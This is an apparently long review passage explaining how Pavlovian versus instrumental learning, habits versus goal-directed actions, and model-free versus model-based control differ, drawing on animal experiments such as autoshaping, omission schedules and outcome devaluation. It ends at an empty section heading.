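# Pavlovian and instrumental learning, habits and goals, model-free and model-based control: three distinctions that are often confused

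## Three distinctions and the questions they answer

Psychologists and computer scientists sort learned behaviour in three ways. The distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning concerns training. In Pavlovian training, food or another event that matters to the learner follows a signal whatever the learner does, while in instrumental training the event depends on the learner's action. The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions concerns a later test, after the food has lost its value. A learner acting out of habit keeps working for the food, while a goal-directed learner stops. The distinction between model-free and model-based control concerns how the learner computes its choices. A model-free learner uses the stored results of past experience, while a model-based learner predicts what each action would lead to.

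The three distinctions have separate origins. The one between Pavlovian and instrumental learning comes from laboratory work on animals in the early twentieth century, and the modern test for habits comes from experiments on rats in the 1980s. The distinction between model-free and model-based control comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. Writers often treat all three as a single contrast between reflexive and intelligent behaviour.

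A hungry rat in a box presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. After a few days the rat presses briskly. Did the food depend on the press, or did it only follow a signal? Would the rat stop pressing if the pellets became worthless to it? Does it press because it has stored a value for pressing, or because it predicts what will follow?

The answers describe different things, and a researcher needs different evidence for each. In the table, a contingency is an arrangement in which an outcome depends on a signal or an action, and an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a choice.

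| Question about the rat | Terms | What it classifies | What evidence answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the food depend on the press, or only on a signal? | Instrumental or Pavlovian | The contingency during training, and the association the rat learned under it | The design of the experiment for the contingency; further tests, such as a change of contingency, for the association |
| Does the rat stop when pellets become worthless? | Goal-directed or habitual | Behaviour under one particular test | The rate of pressing after the pellets lose their value |
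| Does the choice come from a stored value or from a prediction of what follows? | Model-free or model-based | The algorithm behind the choice | Tasks in which the two algorithms would choose differently, and measurements of what goes on inside the learner |

### What the rat can learn

Psychologists describe the rat's situation with three terms. A stimulus is anything the animal can sense, such as a tone, a light or the sight of the lever. A response is something the animal does. An outcome is an event that follows and matters to the animal, here the pellet. Under a Pavlovian contingency, the stimulus predicts the outcome and the response has no effect on it, whereas under an instrumental contingency the outcome depends on the response.

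Pavlovian and instrumental learning can take place in the same chamber. In a procedure from *Stimulus control of habits*, rats first spent about 40 minutes in a chamber where 40 sucrose pellets arrived at irregular intervals, regardless of what the rats did. In the next session, every lever press produced a pellet until the rat had earned 20 from each of two levers. The food was the same in both sessions, but in the first, nothing the rat did could bring a pellet sooner, so it could learn when and where food arrived but not how to get it.

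Learning can be Pavlovian even when an animal responds to a lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe rats that approached and nibbled a lever whose appearance signalled a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth. The sugar came whether or not they nibbled. Dayan and Berridge call a response Pavlovian when a predictive signal elicits it directly, regardless of any effect the response has on whether the outcome arrives. Someone who saw only a rat nibbling a lever could easily think it was working for the sugar.

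Another question is what the rat stores in memory. An association is a link by which one thing brings another to mind or triggers it, and the rat could form three kinds. A stimulus–outcome association links a signal with what it predicts, such as a light with the arrival of a pellet. A response–outcome association links an action with the outcome it produces, such as pressing a lever with getting pellets. A stimulus–response association links a situation directly with an action, so that the sight of the lever triggers pressing, and it contains no information about what pressing used to produce.

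One of the oldest ideas in the field is that a rat could work for food for days and end up with no record of what the work was for. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, contrast the views of two psychologists. Edward Thorndike thought a reward stamps in the link between stimulus and response without becoming part of it, while Edward Tolman thought animals learn which actions lead to which outcomes. On Thorndike's account, the link would never form without the food pellet during training, but the pellet has no further role once the link exists.

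This separates the first two rows of the table, since an instrumental behaviour can be either goal-directed or habitual. A stimulus–response habit is instrumental because the rat acquired it while food depended on pressing, but it contains no response–outcome knowledge. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, also describe habits as products of instrumental conditioning that an animal performs without anticipating a particular outcome. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* follows the usual classification, dividing the systems that control behaviour into Pavlovian and instrumental ones and counting both goal-directed and habitual systems as instrumental.

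A Pavlovian learner can store more about the outcome than an instrumental learner does. A dog that salivates at a bell because the bell makes it expect meat has stored something about the meat, whereas a rat that presses a lever from a pure stimulus–response link has stored nothing about the pellet it earns.

### Habits and the test for them

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for an action to count as goal-directed. The action has to reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and the animal has to want the outcome at the moment of choice. A rat that meets both conditions presses because pressing brings pellets and it wants a pellet now. If it stops wanting pellets, it should press less.

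Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test whether a rat's pressing is goal-directed or habitual. After training, they make the pellets worthless to the rat, then count its presses while delivering no food. A rat that presses less is classed as goal-directed, and one that keeps pressing is classed as habitual, though both learned under an instrumental contingency. The same rat might get either label, depending on how much training it has had before the test. Drummond and Niv report that rats with moderate training press much less after devaluation, whereas rats with extensive training persist.

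The label is therefore operational, meaning that a procedure defines it. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that a researcher can apply it safely only after the test. Inferring from the result that the persistent rat acts from a stimulus–response association is a separate step. So "habit" can mean either an instrumental action that survives devaluation (the test sense) or an action driven by a stimulus–response association (the theoretical sense).

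Using both senses of "habit" could cause confusion because they may not always pick out the same behaviour. The test sense defines a habit negatively, by the rat's failure to adjust, and an animal can fail to adjust for more than one reason. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) traces the controversy over such results to the lack of a positive definition of habit.

A stimulus–response link needs a stimulus, but in an ordinary lever experiment it is hard to say what that stimulus is. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, designed a task to avoid this problem. Their rats had to wait for the lever to slide into the chamber and then press it five times for a reward. The lever's movement and noise gave each run of presses a definite starting signal that a habit could attach to.

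### States, rewards and stored values

In reinforcement learning, the learner, here the rat, is called an agent. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A reward is a number that measures how good or bad the immediate result was. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the rat's policy might be to press the lever nine times in ten when it is in this box with the lever out. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action.

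State and action correspond fairly well to stimulus and response, but reward corresponds less neatly to outcome. An outcome is a particular thing, such as a pellet with a taste and a smell, while a reward is only a number, and a grain pellet and a drop of sugar water might produce the same number. An agent that stores only the numbers, without a record of which food produced each one, cannot work out later which numbers to change when one food goes bad.

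Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, add two parts to the formal description of a task. The transition function specifies how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the reward function specifies how good or bad the resulting events are. A model is the agent's own representation of these two functions. Model-based algorithms use a model to compare the consequences of different actions before choosing. Model-free algorithms choose without a model, using either a running estimate of how well each action has turned out or a stored tendency to take one action or another.

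Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to the rat, and a model-free learner has stored a value of 1 for pressing the lever. If the pellet's worth then falls to 0, the stored value stays at 1 until the learner presses the lever, receives a worthless pellet and corrects the estimate. A model-based learner that knows pressing yields a pellet and that the pellet is now worth 0 calculates that pressing is worth 0 without having to press.

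The model-free learner could not correct its estimate with more computation, either. As Drummond and Niv explain, the stored estimate, which they call a cached value, is an expected total of future rewards. The algorithm keeps no breakdown of that total, so it cannot remove the part that has changed.

Collins and Cockburn give a more everyday example. On the way to lunch at the main cafeteria, a student finds a stand offering samples from a new café elsewhere on campus, and the samples are much better than the cafeteria's food. The next day, a student using a model-based strategy would plan a route to the café from a map of the campus. With a model-free strategy, the student would go back to the cafeteria, because going there has been rewarding before and was especially rewarding yesterday, when the pleasure of the samples added to the stored value of that choice.

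The persistent rat and the student who returns to the cafeteria may be the same case, but their behaviour alone doesn't show this. The model-free label describes the computation that led to a behaviour. The devaluation test measures only the behaviour, which more than one computation can produce. Collins and Cockburn call it "deceptively difficult" to assign behaviour to one algorithm alone.

### The merged picture

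On the merged view, Pavlovian, habitual and model-free behaviour form one group, and instrumental, goal-directed and model-based behaviour form another. An animal showing the first kind of behaviour responds quickly to a stimulus without considering the result, while one showing the second considers what its actions will bring and picks the best. Dolan and Dayan call this contrast reflexive versus reflective, and they treat habitual versus goal-directed and model-free versus model-based as other literatures' names for the two ends of what is probably a spectrum.

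Specialists have mostly linked the terms in pairs. Drummond and Niv map model-based choice onto Tolman's action–outcome learning and model-free choice onto Thorndike's stimulus–response learning. O'Doherty and colleagues group reflexes, Pavlovian responses and stimulus–response habits as stimulus-driven control, which they contrast with goal-directed control. Dayan and Berridge report that computational work had, with few exceptions, treated Pavlovian prediction as model-free. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues write in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that researchers often use "model-free" and "habitual" interchangeably, and likewise "model-based" and "goal-directed". A reader who accepts all these pairings will largely merge the three distinctions into one.

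One trade-off appears to explain why a brain would have two systems. Planning with a model adapts at once to a change in the world, but searching through many possible futures is slow and takes a lot of computation. Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value becomes accurate only after long experience. An animal should therefore plan at first and rely on stored values later. This fits the results from rats fairly well, since devaluation loses its effect after long training.

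The picture also made a loose psychological idea precise. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual* attributes the enthusiasm for the model-free and model-based framework to its promise of exact definitions and its connection with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Cells that release dopamine respond in brief bursts that track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Model-free algorithms use the same difference to correct their stored values. The framework is appealing because it links a rat's habit to an equation, and the equation to a type of brain cell. Miller and colleagues credit it with new insight into addiction, impulsivity and moral judgement.

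The merger also affects how people think about artificial neural networks. A network's training algorithm is the rule that changes its weights (its adjustable internal numbers), and its trained computation is whatever it does once the weights stop changing. Developers train many networks with model-free algorithms, and an observer who confuses the algorithm with the computation may wrongly conclude that these networks can contain only reflexes or habits.

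The view that merges the three distinctions into one is weakest where it equates instrumental with goal-directed behavior. Habits are by definition not goal-directed, yet Drummond and Niv, and O'Doherty and colleagues, accept that they are instrumental. *Multiple Systems for Value Learning* accordingly counts three systems, the Pavlovian, the habitual and the goal-directed, rather than the merged view's two.

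The other links are empirical claims about how brains work, so experiments can count against them. Dayan and Berridge argue that Pavlovian and instrumental learning each occur in both model-free and model-based forms. *Safety out of control* also states that the predictions behind some Pavlovian responses can be of either kind. Miller and colleagues dispute the link between habits and model-free learning, which had seemed the most secure. They argue that a habit may form through repetition alone, in which case it need not involve any stored value.

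## Learning from signals and from consequences, 1900s to 1970s

The distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning is the oldest of the three, and it began with two sets of experiments. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov gave dogs a signal, such as a bell, and then food. The dogs came to salivate at the signal, though nothing they did affected when the food came. In the United States, Edward Thorndike shut young cats in small boxes with various latches. A cat that worked the latch got out and reached food. Over repeated trials in the same box, the movement that opened the latch became more likely.

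Thorndike's explanation was the law of effect. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, quote the original wording: when an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected to the situation". Under this law, satisfaction strengthens a stimulus–response association, which contains no information about the food outside the box.

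The American psychologist B. F. Skinner also used the name "law of effect", but only for the observation that animals repeat responses that bring rewards. Lewon and Domjan point out that this usage leaves out Thorndike's theory. The observation holds whether the animal stores a stimulus–response association, a response–outcome association or both.

Many early behaviourists tried to explain actions like the cat's as conditioned reflexes of Pavlov's kind. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, trace the view that there are two separate learning processes to papers that Skinner and the Polish physiologists Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller published in 1937. For Skinner, a Pavlovian response was a reflex elicited by a stimulus, mostly in glands and smooth muscle. An instrumental response, which he called an operant, acted on the animal's surroundings and had no obvious trigger.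 Skinner argued that the two required separate analysis because a reward follows a stimulus in one procedure and depends on a response in the other. Lewon and Domjan object that Skinner treated a difference between procedures as a difference between learning processes. In practice, a single procedure nearly always engages both processes.

### Two contingencies in one experiment

Suppose a rat learns to run down an alley to a box of food. Running gets the rat to the food, so the contingency is instrumental. But the sight of the alley also precedes food on every trial, so the alley signals food. If rats tend to approach whatever signals food, this one could run without having learned that running leads to food.

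Pavlov's dogs raise the same difficulty in reverse. Ghirlanda and colleagues note that a dog might salivate at the bell because saliva makes the food easier to chew or improves its taste, in which case the better meal rewards the salivating. They cite experiments in which rewards did reinforce salivation, and others in which a Pavlovian contingency altered lever pressing. An experimenter therefore cannot tell the two kinds of learning apart by which part of the body responds.

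Pavlovian and instrumental contingencies overlap in every ordinary experiment. Donahoe observes in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event* that some behaviour must come before the food in a Pavlovian procedure, and some stimulus must come before it in an instrumental one. Ghirlanda and colleagues add that an animal can hardly know which kind of experiment it is in. Some later theorists concluded that the distinction matters only to experimenters. Those who wanted to keep it needed a procedure in which the two contingencies would have different effects on behaviour.

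### Autoshaping

For Skinner's followers, the standard example of an instrumental response was a pigeon pecking a lit disc, called a key, to get grain. Experimenters usually taught pigeons to do this by shaping, or rewarding closer and closer approximations to a peck. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins omitted the shaping. They lit the key and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whatever the pigeon did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point in two sessions of 80 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. The procedure became known as autoshaping.

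The grain could have rewarded the pecking by accident, because a peck made just before grain arrives might grow stronger even if the grain would have come anyway. This cannot explain a pigeon's first peck, since no grain had yet followed one. Lewon and Domjan recount that Brown and Jenkins therefore focused on when the first peck occurred. It came more readily when the light preceded the food than when the food preceded the light or the two came at unrelated times. The comparison shows that the signal can start the pecking, but accidental rewards might still have kept it going.

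Peterson and colleagues soon found the same thing in rats. They slid a lit lever into the chamber for 15 seconds before each delivery of food, and the rats licked and gnawed it. When the reward was pleasurable brain stimulation instead, the rats mostly sniffed and pawed the lever. In both cases they treated the lever rather as they would treat the reward it predicted. Accidental reward alone gives no obvious reason for the movements to differ.

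### The omission schedule

An omission schedule prevents accidental reward of the response. Food follows the signal on every trial except those in which the animal responds. A response that depends on its consequences should therefore die out, whereas one that the signal elicits should continue as long as food follows the signal often enough.

Sheffield devised the schedule to study salivation in dogs. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating at the signal over 800 trials, even though salivating cancelled the food.

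In 1969 Williams and Williams tried the schedule on pigeons. A key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the pigeon pecked the key, which turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Ten birds trained this way from the first pairing of light and food, so grain had never followed a peck at the key. All ten began to peck it, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had first received grain for pecking, pecked slightly less often when the schedule changed but kept pecking across more than 1,000 trials. Psychologists call this result negative automaintenance.

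The birds might still have carried over a habit from ordinary meals, since pecking at grain had always fed them. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, ruled this out by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that they never approached or touched food or water themselves. Under an omission schedule, the chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and directed feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do this when the key signalled sand.

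The pigeons pecked less under omission, but that alone doesn't show that they were sensitive to the penalty for pecking. Each peck cancels a delivery of grain, so a bird that pecks a lot sees the light followed by food less often, and the light becomes a weaker signal. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, separated the two effects by giving each pigeon trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and trials with a white key, where a peck had no effect. They matched the frequency of food on white trials to what the bird had obtained on red ones, so the colours were equally good signals. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty for pecking the red key, but they still pecked it.

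Pigeons also differ from one another, and the size of the effect is in dispute. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that some birds learned to hold back and collected most of the available food, and that birds unable to hold back could shift their pecks to another lit key where pecking did no harm. A later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking, possibly because the light stayed on for a fixed time even after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues suggest instead that some pigeons are drawn to the signal and others to the feeder, as happens with rats. They reproduced both sets of results in simulations based on this assumption, but they chose the settings by hand to fit the data, so the simulations show only that the explanation is plausible.

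Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, describe how a pigeon could learn that pecking costs it food and peck anyway. Their simulated pigeon learns a value for each action. Holding back is always followed by food, so its value approaches 1, and pecking never is, so its value stays at 0. The pigeon also learns a value for the lit key, equal to the proportion of trials on which food follows it, and this value adds a push towards pecking. Once behaviour settles down, food follows the light exactly as often as the pigeon holds back. If *p* is the probability of holding back, their equation for choice becomes

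*p* = σ(*μ*[(1 − *ω*) − *ωp*])

where *ω* is the weight of the Pavlovian push, between 0 and 1, and *μ* sets how strongly the pigeon favours the better-supported action. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. When *μ* is 5 and *ω* is 0, the pigeon holds back on about 99% of trials. When *ω* is 0.8, it holds back on only about 40%, although it has learned the value of each action correctly.

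The term *ωp* also explains why the pigeon pecks on some trials but not others. The more often it holds back, the more reliably the light predicts food, and the stronger the urge to peck. If it pecked on every trial, food would never follow the light and the urge would fade. But Dayan and colleagues assume that the light encourages pecking, and their model doesn't explain why it encourages that movement rather than another.

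### The bidirectional test

In the other test, the experimenter first gives food only if the animal makes one response to a signal, then only if it makes the opposite response. The signal predicts food equally well in both phases, so an animal that switches must be responding to the relation between its movement and the food.

Bradfield, Hart and Balleine (2013), in *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, cite an experiment in which Grindley trained guinea pigs to turn their heads to one side when a buzzer sounded, for a reward of carrot. The guinea pigs readily reversed when Grindley required a turn to the other side. Rats can also learn to withhold a lever press to get a pellet, and to push a lever either up or down for the same reward.

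The bidirectional test has a gap because opposite movements leave the animal with slightly different views. Lewon and Domjan argue that what a rat sees after pushing a rod left and what it sees after pushing it right could act as separate signals for food. They doubt that any procedure can produce instrumental learning without Pavlovian learning, because some stimulus always precedes the reward. The omission schedule can isolate a Pavlovian response, but no equivalent procedure isolates an instrumental one.

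The tests matter most when researchers want to know what each part of the brain does. In experiments that Bradfield and colleagues review, rabbits could avoid a shock by turning a wheel when a tone sounded, and damage to certain regions of the thalamus, deep in the brain, impaired the learning. These regions may serve instrumental learning, but the shock came only after the tone, so the turning could also have been a Pavlovian reaction to a danger signal. The original experimenters did not reverse the direction of the turn or penalise turning, so they could not tell which kind of learning the damage had impaired.

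### Hershberger's chicks

Wayne Hershberger turned the rat-in-the-alley problem into an experiment for a doctoral dissertation in the early 1960s. The best-known account is Hershberger (1986), *An approach through the looking-glass*. Hershberger put 40 hungry chicks in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Light sensors tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did.

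If the cup was 10 cm ahead and a chick walked 10 cm towards it, the cup moved 20 cm away and ended up 20 cm ahead. If the chick instead walked 10 cm away from the cup, the cup followed for 20 cm and reached the chick, so the chick could get the food only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it on 94% of trials if their whole visible surroundings moved with it and on 99% if the cup moved alone. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, the success rates were only 22% and 35%, respectively, and most chicks kept chasing the cup away. With the machinery switched off at the end, the same chicks reached the food on nearly every trial, so neither weakness nor lack of hunger explains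 the failures.

The chicks that had to walk away from the cup when it moved alone improved at first and then got worse. They learned to go to the place where they and the cup would meet, but with practice they began to turn towards the cup too early and then chased it. One chick whose whole surroundings moved failed on only six of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways, kept its eyes above the cup and sidestepped until a piece of glittering tape was in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup like the others.

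Dayan and colleagues count the chicks' behaviour as Pavlovian, an urge to approach food that overrides the action that would get it. Hershberger called approach instrumental. In his explanation, a chick chooses what it wants to see, a food cup growing larger, and its legs automatically correct any difference between that and what it actually sees. In the reversed runway, every correction made the difference bigger. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, which differ on whether the chick is pursuing a goal. But under both, the chick can't freely choose to walk away from a cup it is trying to reach.

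### Why these responses look purposeful

A chick running after food and a pigeon pecking a lit key both seem to be trying to eat. The behaviour looks purposeful because moving towards signs of food usually leads to food in nature, where food seldom retreats at twice an animal's speed. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, attribute Pavlovian responses to evolution, which built them in because they were useful to the species. These responses may therefore serve a purpose without the animal having learned that they do.

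An animal's response depends on the signal as well as the outcome. Lewon and Domjan describe work in which rats approached a light that signalled food but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicking sound. Either movement would make sense for an animal looking for food, so the only way to tell whether the rat moved in order to get food is to change what the movement leads to.

A response is therefore usually classed as Pavlovian if it depends on the relation between the stimulus and the outcome, and not on any relation between the response and the outcome, however purposeful it looks. This criterion is associated with the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, whose 1983 book Dayan and colleagues cite for the principle that contingency separates the two kinds of learning. By this criterion the pigeons' persistent pecking is Pavlovian, even though pecking moves the head and body and affects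 the world, which Skinner had taken as marks of an operant. The criterion does not classify whole animals or episodes, however. The pigeons' sensitivity to the red key's penalty suggests that both kinds of learning were at work in the same birds.

Pavlovian and instrumental learning can also compete in an animal that starts by doing what the trainer wants. In 1961 Breland and Breland described animals that learned to drop an object into a chute for food and later became unable to let go of it. The object had come to signal food, and the animals treated it like food. The Brelands called such cases the misbehaviour of organisms.

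### Pavlovian–instrumental transfer

In an early theory that combined the two kinds of learning, Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence proposed that an animal working for food learns through Pavlovian conditioning to anticipate it, and that this anticipation triggers the action. If so, signs of anticipation should appear before the action. But when researchers measured salivation during instrumental training, they found that it could begin before, during or after the action. In experiments on avoiding shock, conditioned fear faded with long training while the animals went on avoiding. Lewon and Domjan note that the experimenters may have measured the wrong sign of anticipation, but nobody had a principled way to choose the right one.

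Rescorla and Solomon proposed instead that a Pavlovian signal produces a motivational or emotional state, which should alter how vigorously an animal performs an action it has already learned. Experimenters can test this by training the signal and the action separately and bringing them together only in a final test. The signal's effect on the action is called Pavlovian–instrumental transfer.

William Estes had already run an experiment of this kind, in which rats first heard a tone followed by food in a chamber with no lever. A lever then appeared, and the rats learned to press it for food. Finally, Estes stopped the food and played the tone from time to time while the rats pressed. They pressed more during the tone. The tone had never accompanied rewarded pressing, so reward could not have strengthened a link between the two. What the rats had learned about the tone was Pavlovian, yet it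 changed the rate of an instrumental action.

A signal for something unpleasant can have the opposite effect. Estes and Skinner sometimes played a tone followed by a brief shock while rats pressed a lever for food. After a few pairings, the rats almost stopped pressing whenever the tone sounded and resumed when it ended, even though pressing still earned just as much food.

Transfer can be general or specific. In general transfer, a signal for one reward increases work for a different reward, as would happen if the signal simply made the animal more motivated. In specific transfer, the signal makes the animal favour the action that earns the same reward. Colwill and Rescorla found that a tone paired with pellets increased actions that had earned pellets, relative to actions that had earned something else. A general increase in motivation cannot explain this difference. Bradfield and colleagues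 propose that the tone reminds the animal of pellets, and thinking of pellets reminds it of the action that used to produce them.

### Two kinds of learning and the question of a model

Specific transfer shows that animals can store which outcome a signal predicts and which outcome an action earns, but not that they use this knowledge to work out what an action is worth. A tone could prompt a rat to press a lever by bringing pellets to mind, even if the rat never calculated whether pellets were worth having at that moment.

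Omission schedules also do not show whether a pigeon's behaviour is model-free or model-based. Dayan and colleagues simulate a pigeon that persists in pecking using only stored values for the lit key and the two actions, a choice they made for simplicity. Lesaint and colleagues also simulate birds that persist, but theirs have two systems. A model-free system draws them to the key, while a model-based system predicts that a peck will cancel the food and favours holding back. A real pigeon that holds back may foresee the missing grain, or it may only have a higher stored value for holding back. Similarly, the lit key may make the pigeon expect grain in particular, or it may just have acquired a value of its own.

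## Devaluation tests and the meaning of habit, from 1981

Omission schedules and bidirectional tests can show whether a response depends on its consequences, but not what the animal remembers about them. Between 1974 and 1980 several experimenters tried to find out by devaluing the food that rats had learned to work for. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, report that all these attempts failed. The rats kept pressing, as Thorndike's theory predicts.

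### The first successful experiment

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Some rats earned sugar pellets and got grain pellets free, and others had the reverse. In one experiment the earned and free foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

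The experimenters then removed the lever. They let each rat eat one of the foods and then made the rat ill, until it refused that food. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it delivered nothing. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

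Removing the lever mattered because rats that fell ill while pressing might have avoided the lever itself, without remembering what it produced. The control rats had eaten the same foods in the same chamber and had also been ill, so a general effect of illness would have slowed pressing in both groups. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

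Psychologists call a test without the outcome an extinction test, because unrewarded pressing gradually dies out. If the lever had instead delivered pellets that now disgusted the rats, a rat with only a stimulus–response association or a cached value would have pressed, received a nasty pellet and begun to press less. It would soon have looked like a rat that knew from the start what the lever produced. Balleine and Dezfouli report that when the devalued food follows each press, rats with extensive training do cut back about as fast as rats with modest training.

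The test included no food, so a rat could not learn anything new about the result of pressing. It had learned during training that pressing produced a certain food, and it had learned later, with no lever present, that the food was repellent. It had to combine these two facts to press less.

Many laboratories now devalue food by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* describes a typical version, in which mice ate freely for an hour and then had access to the lever for five minutes, with no food delivered. Each group ate the kind of pellets it had earned before one test and ordinary grain before the other, so that being full could not by itself explain a difference.

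### Two criteria and a second test

For Dickinson, a goal-directed action depends on a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for the outcome. Devaluation removes the desire without changing the belief. A second test, contingency degradation, targets the belief: the animal no longer needs to act to get the food, which is still as desirable as before.

Bradfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbit and colleagues in which rats pressed one lever for pellets and another for sucrose. The experimenters then also delivered one of these foods free, while both levers continued to work. The rats pressed less on the lever whose food came free but kept up their pressing on the other. This preference lasted through a ten-minute extinction test. If the free food had merely filled the rats up or kept them busy eating, they should have slowed down on both levers.

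An action has to pass both tests to count as goal-directed, partly because, as Balleine and Dezfouli note, many Pavlovian responses also weaken when the outcome loses its value. In practice, most researchers use only devaluation.

### Overtraining

A year after the first success, Adams found that rats could also fail the test. According to Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, one group of rats received food for 100 lever presses and another for 500. Adams then devalued the food for some rats in each group. In the extinction test, devaluation reduced pressing among the rats with 100 rewarded presses but not among those with 500.

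Psychologists usually explain this result by supposing that the two kinds of association form side by side. Response–outcome knowledge controls lever pressing at first, while the stimulus–response association strengthens with each reward until it takes over. But Dickinson argued in 1985 that response–outcome knowledge loses its influence because the rat no longer experiences the connection between how much it presses and how much it eats, not because of the amount of training itself. After long training, a rat presses at a high, steady rate, so it seldom has periods of little pressing and little food.

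The overtraining result is less secure than its fame suggests. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, report that other laboratories have had difficulty repeating it with the type of reward schedule that Adams used. Other procedures have succeeded. Smith and Graybiel, for example, found that rats kept running to a maze arm that held a devalued food, but only after extended training. However, it is hard to isolate an instrumental habit in a maze, because its cues can also attract the animal as Pavlovian signals.

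### Ratio and interval schedules

If Dickinson was right, a rat should also quickly become insensitive to devaluation whenever pressing more brings hardly any more food. This is true of interval schedules, because food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson compare this to nectar, which runs out when an animal takes it and then slowly returns. Under a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance of producing food, however long the rat has waited.

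Let *B* be the number of presses per minute and *Y* the number of pellets per minute. On a ratio schedule,

*Y* = *nB*

where *n* is the chance that a press produces a pellet. On an interval schedule, a common approximation is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

where *t* is the average interval in minutes and *a* depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. Suppose a rat doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute. On a ratio schedule with *n* = 0.1, its food doubles from 1 pellet a minute to 2. On an interval schedule with *t* = 1 and *a* = 1, its food rises only from about 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95. The rat on the interval schedule has little opportunity to discover that its own effort matters.

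All the failed experiments before 1981 had used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly. Rats press more slowly on interval schedules, so the experimenters had to rule out differences in food supply as the explanation. In one comparison, they gave each rat on a ratio schedule the same chance of food per press as a partner on an interval schedule. In another, they matched how often food arrived. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

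People also judge their actions to be less effective under interval schedules. In an experiment by Reed, participants pressed a space bar in a fictional investment task. They rated their presses as a stronger cause of the outcome on ratio schedules, even when the chance or the rate of the outcome was the same on both schedules.

Interval schedules also reward waiting, since the longer a rat pauses, the more likely its next press is to produce food. Perez and Dickinson doubt that this difference between the schedules explains the rats' behaviour, citing an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson. Rats that could choose between two levers, each on an interval schedule and each producing a different food, still pressed less for a devalued food after extensive training. Rats with one lever on a matched schedule, who received the second food free, did not. Both groups were equally likely to earn food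 by waiting, so the difference must come from having a choice. A rat that moves between levers keeps experiencing periods when it neither presses one of them nor gets that lever's food.

But perhaps earning two foods just makes an animal remember each in more detail. Klossek and colleagues tested this with 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly pictures on a screen to see clips from two cartoons. Half the children always saw both butterflies and could choose between them. The other half saw one butterfly at a time but earned about the same number of clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then showed three clips from one cartoon five times, which presumably made it boring. In a one-minute test without clips, the children who had been able to choose favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon, but the others showed no such preference.

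The result suggests that choice matters, since both groups had earned both cartoons. But the children without a choice may not have formed a habit. Their training took about six minutes, which is very little time for a stimulus–response association to come to control behaviour, and they had never seen both butterflies together before the test.

An animal's behavior can be habitual in one setting and not in another. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gremel and Costa trained mice to press a lever for the same food in two settings, one with a ratio schedule and the other with an interval schedule. The same mouse could be sensitive to devaluation in the ratio setting and insensitive in the interval setting.

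### When an animal does not know the new value

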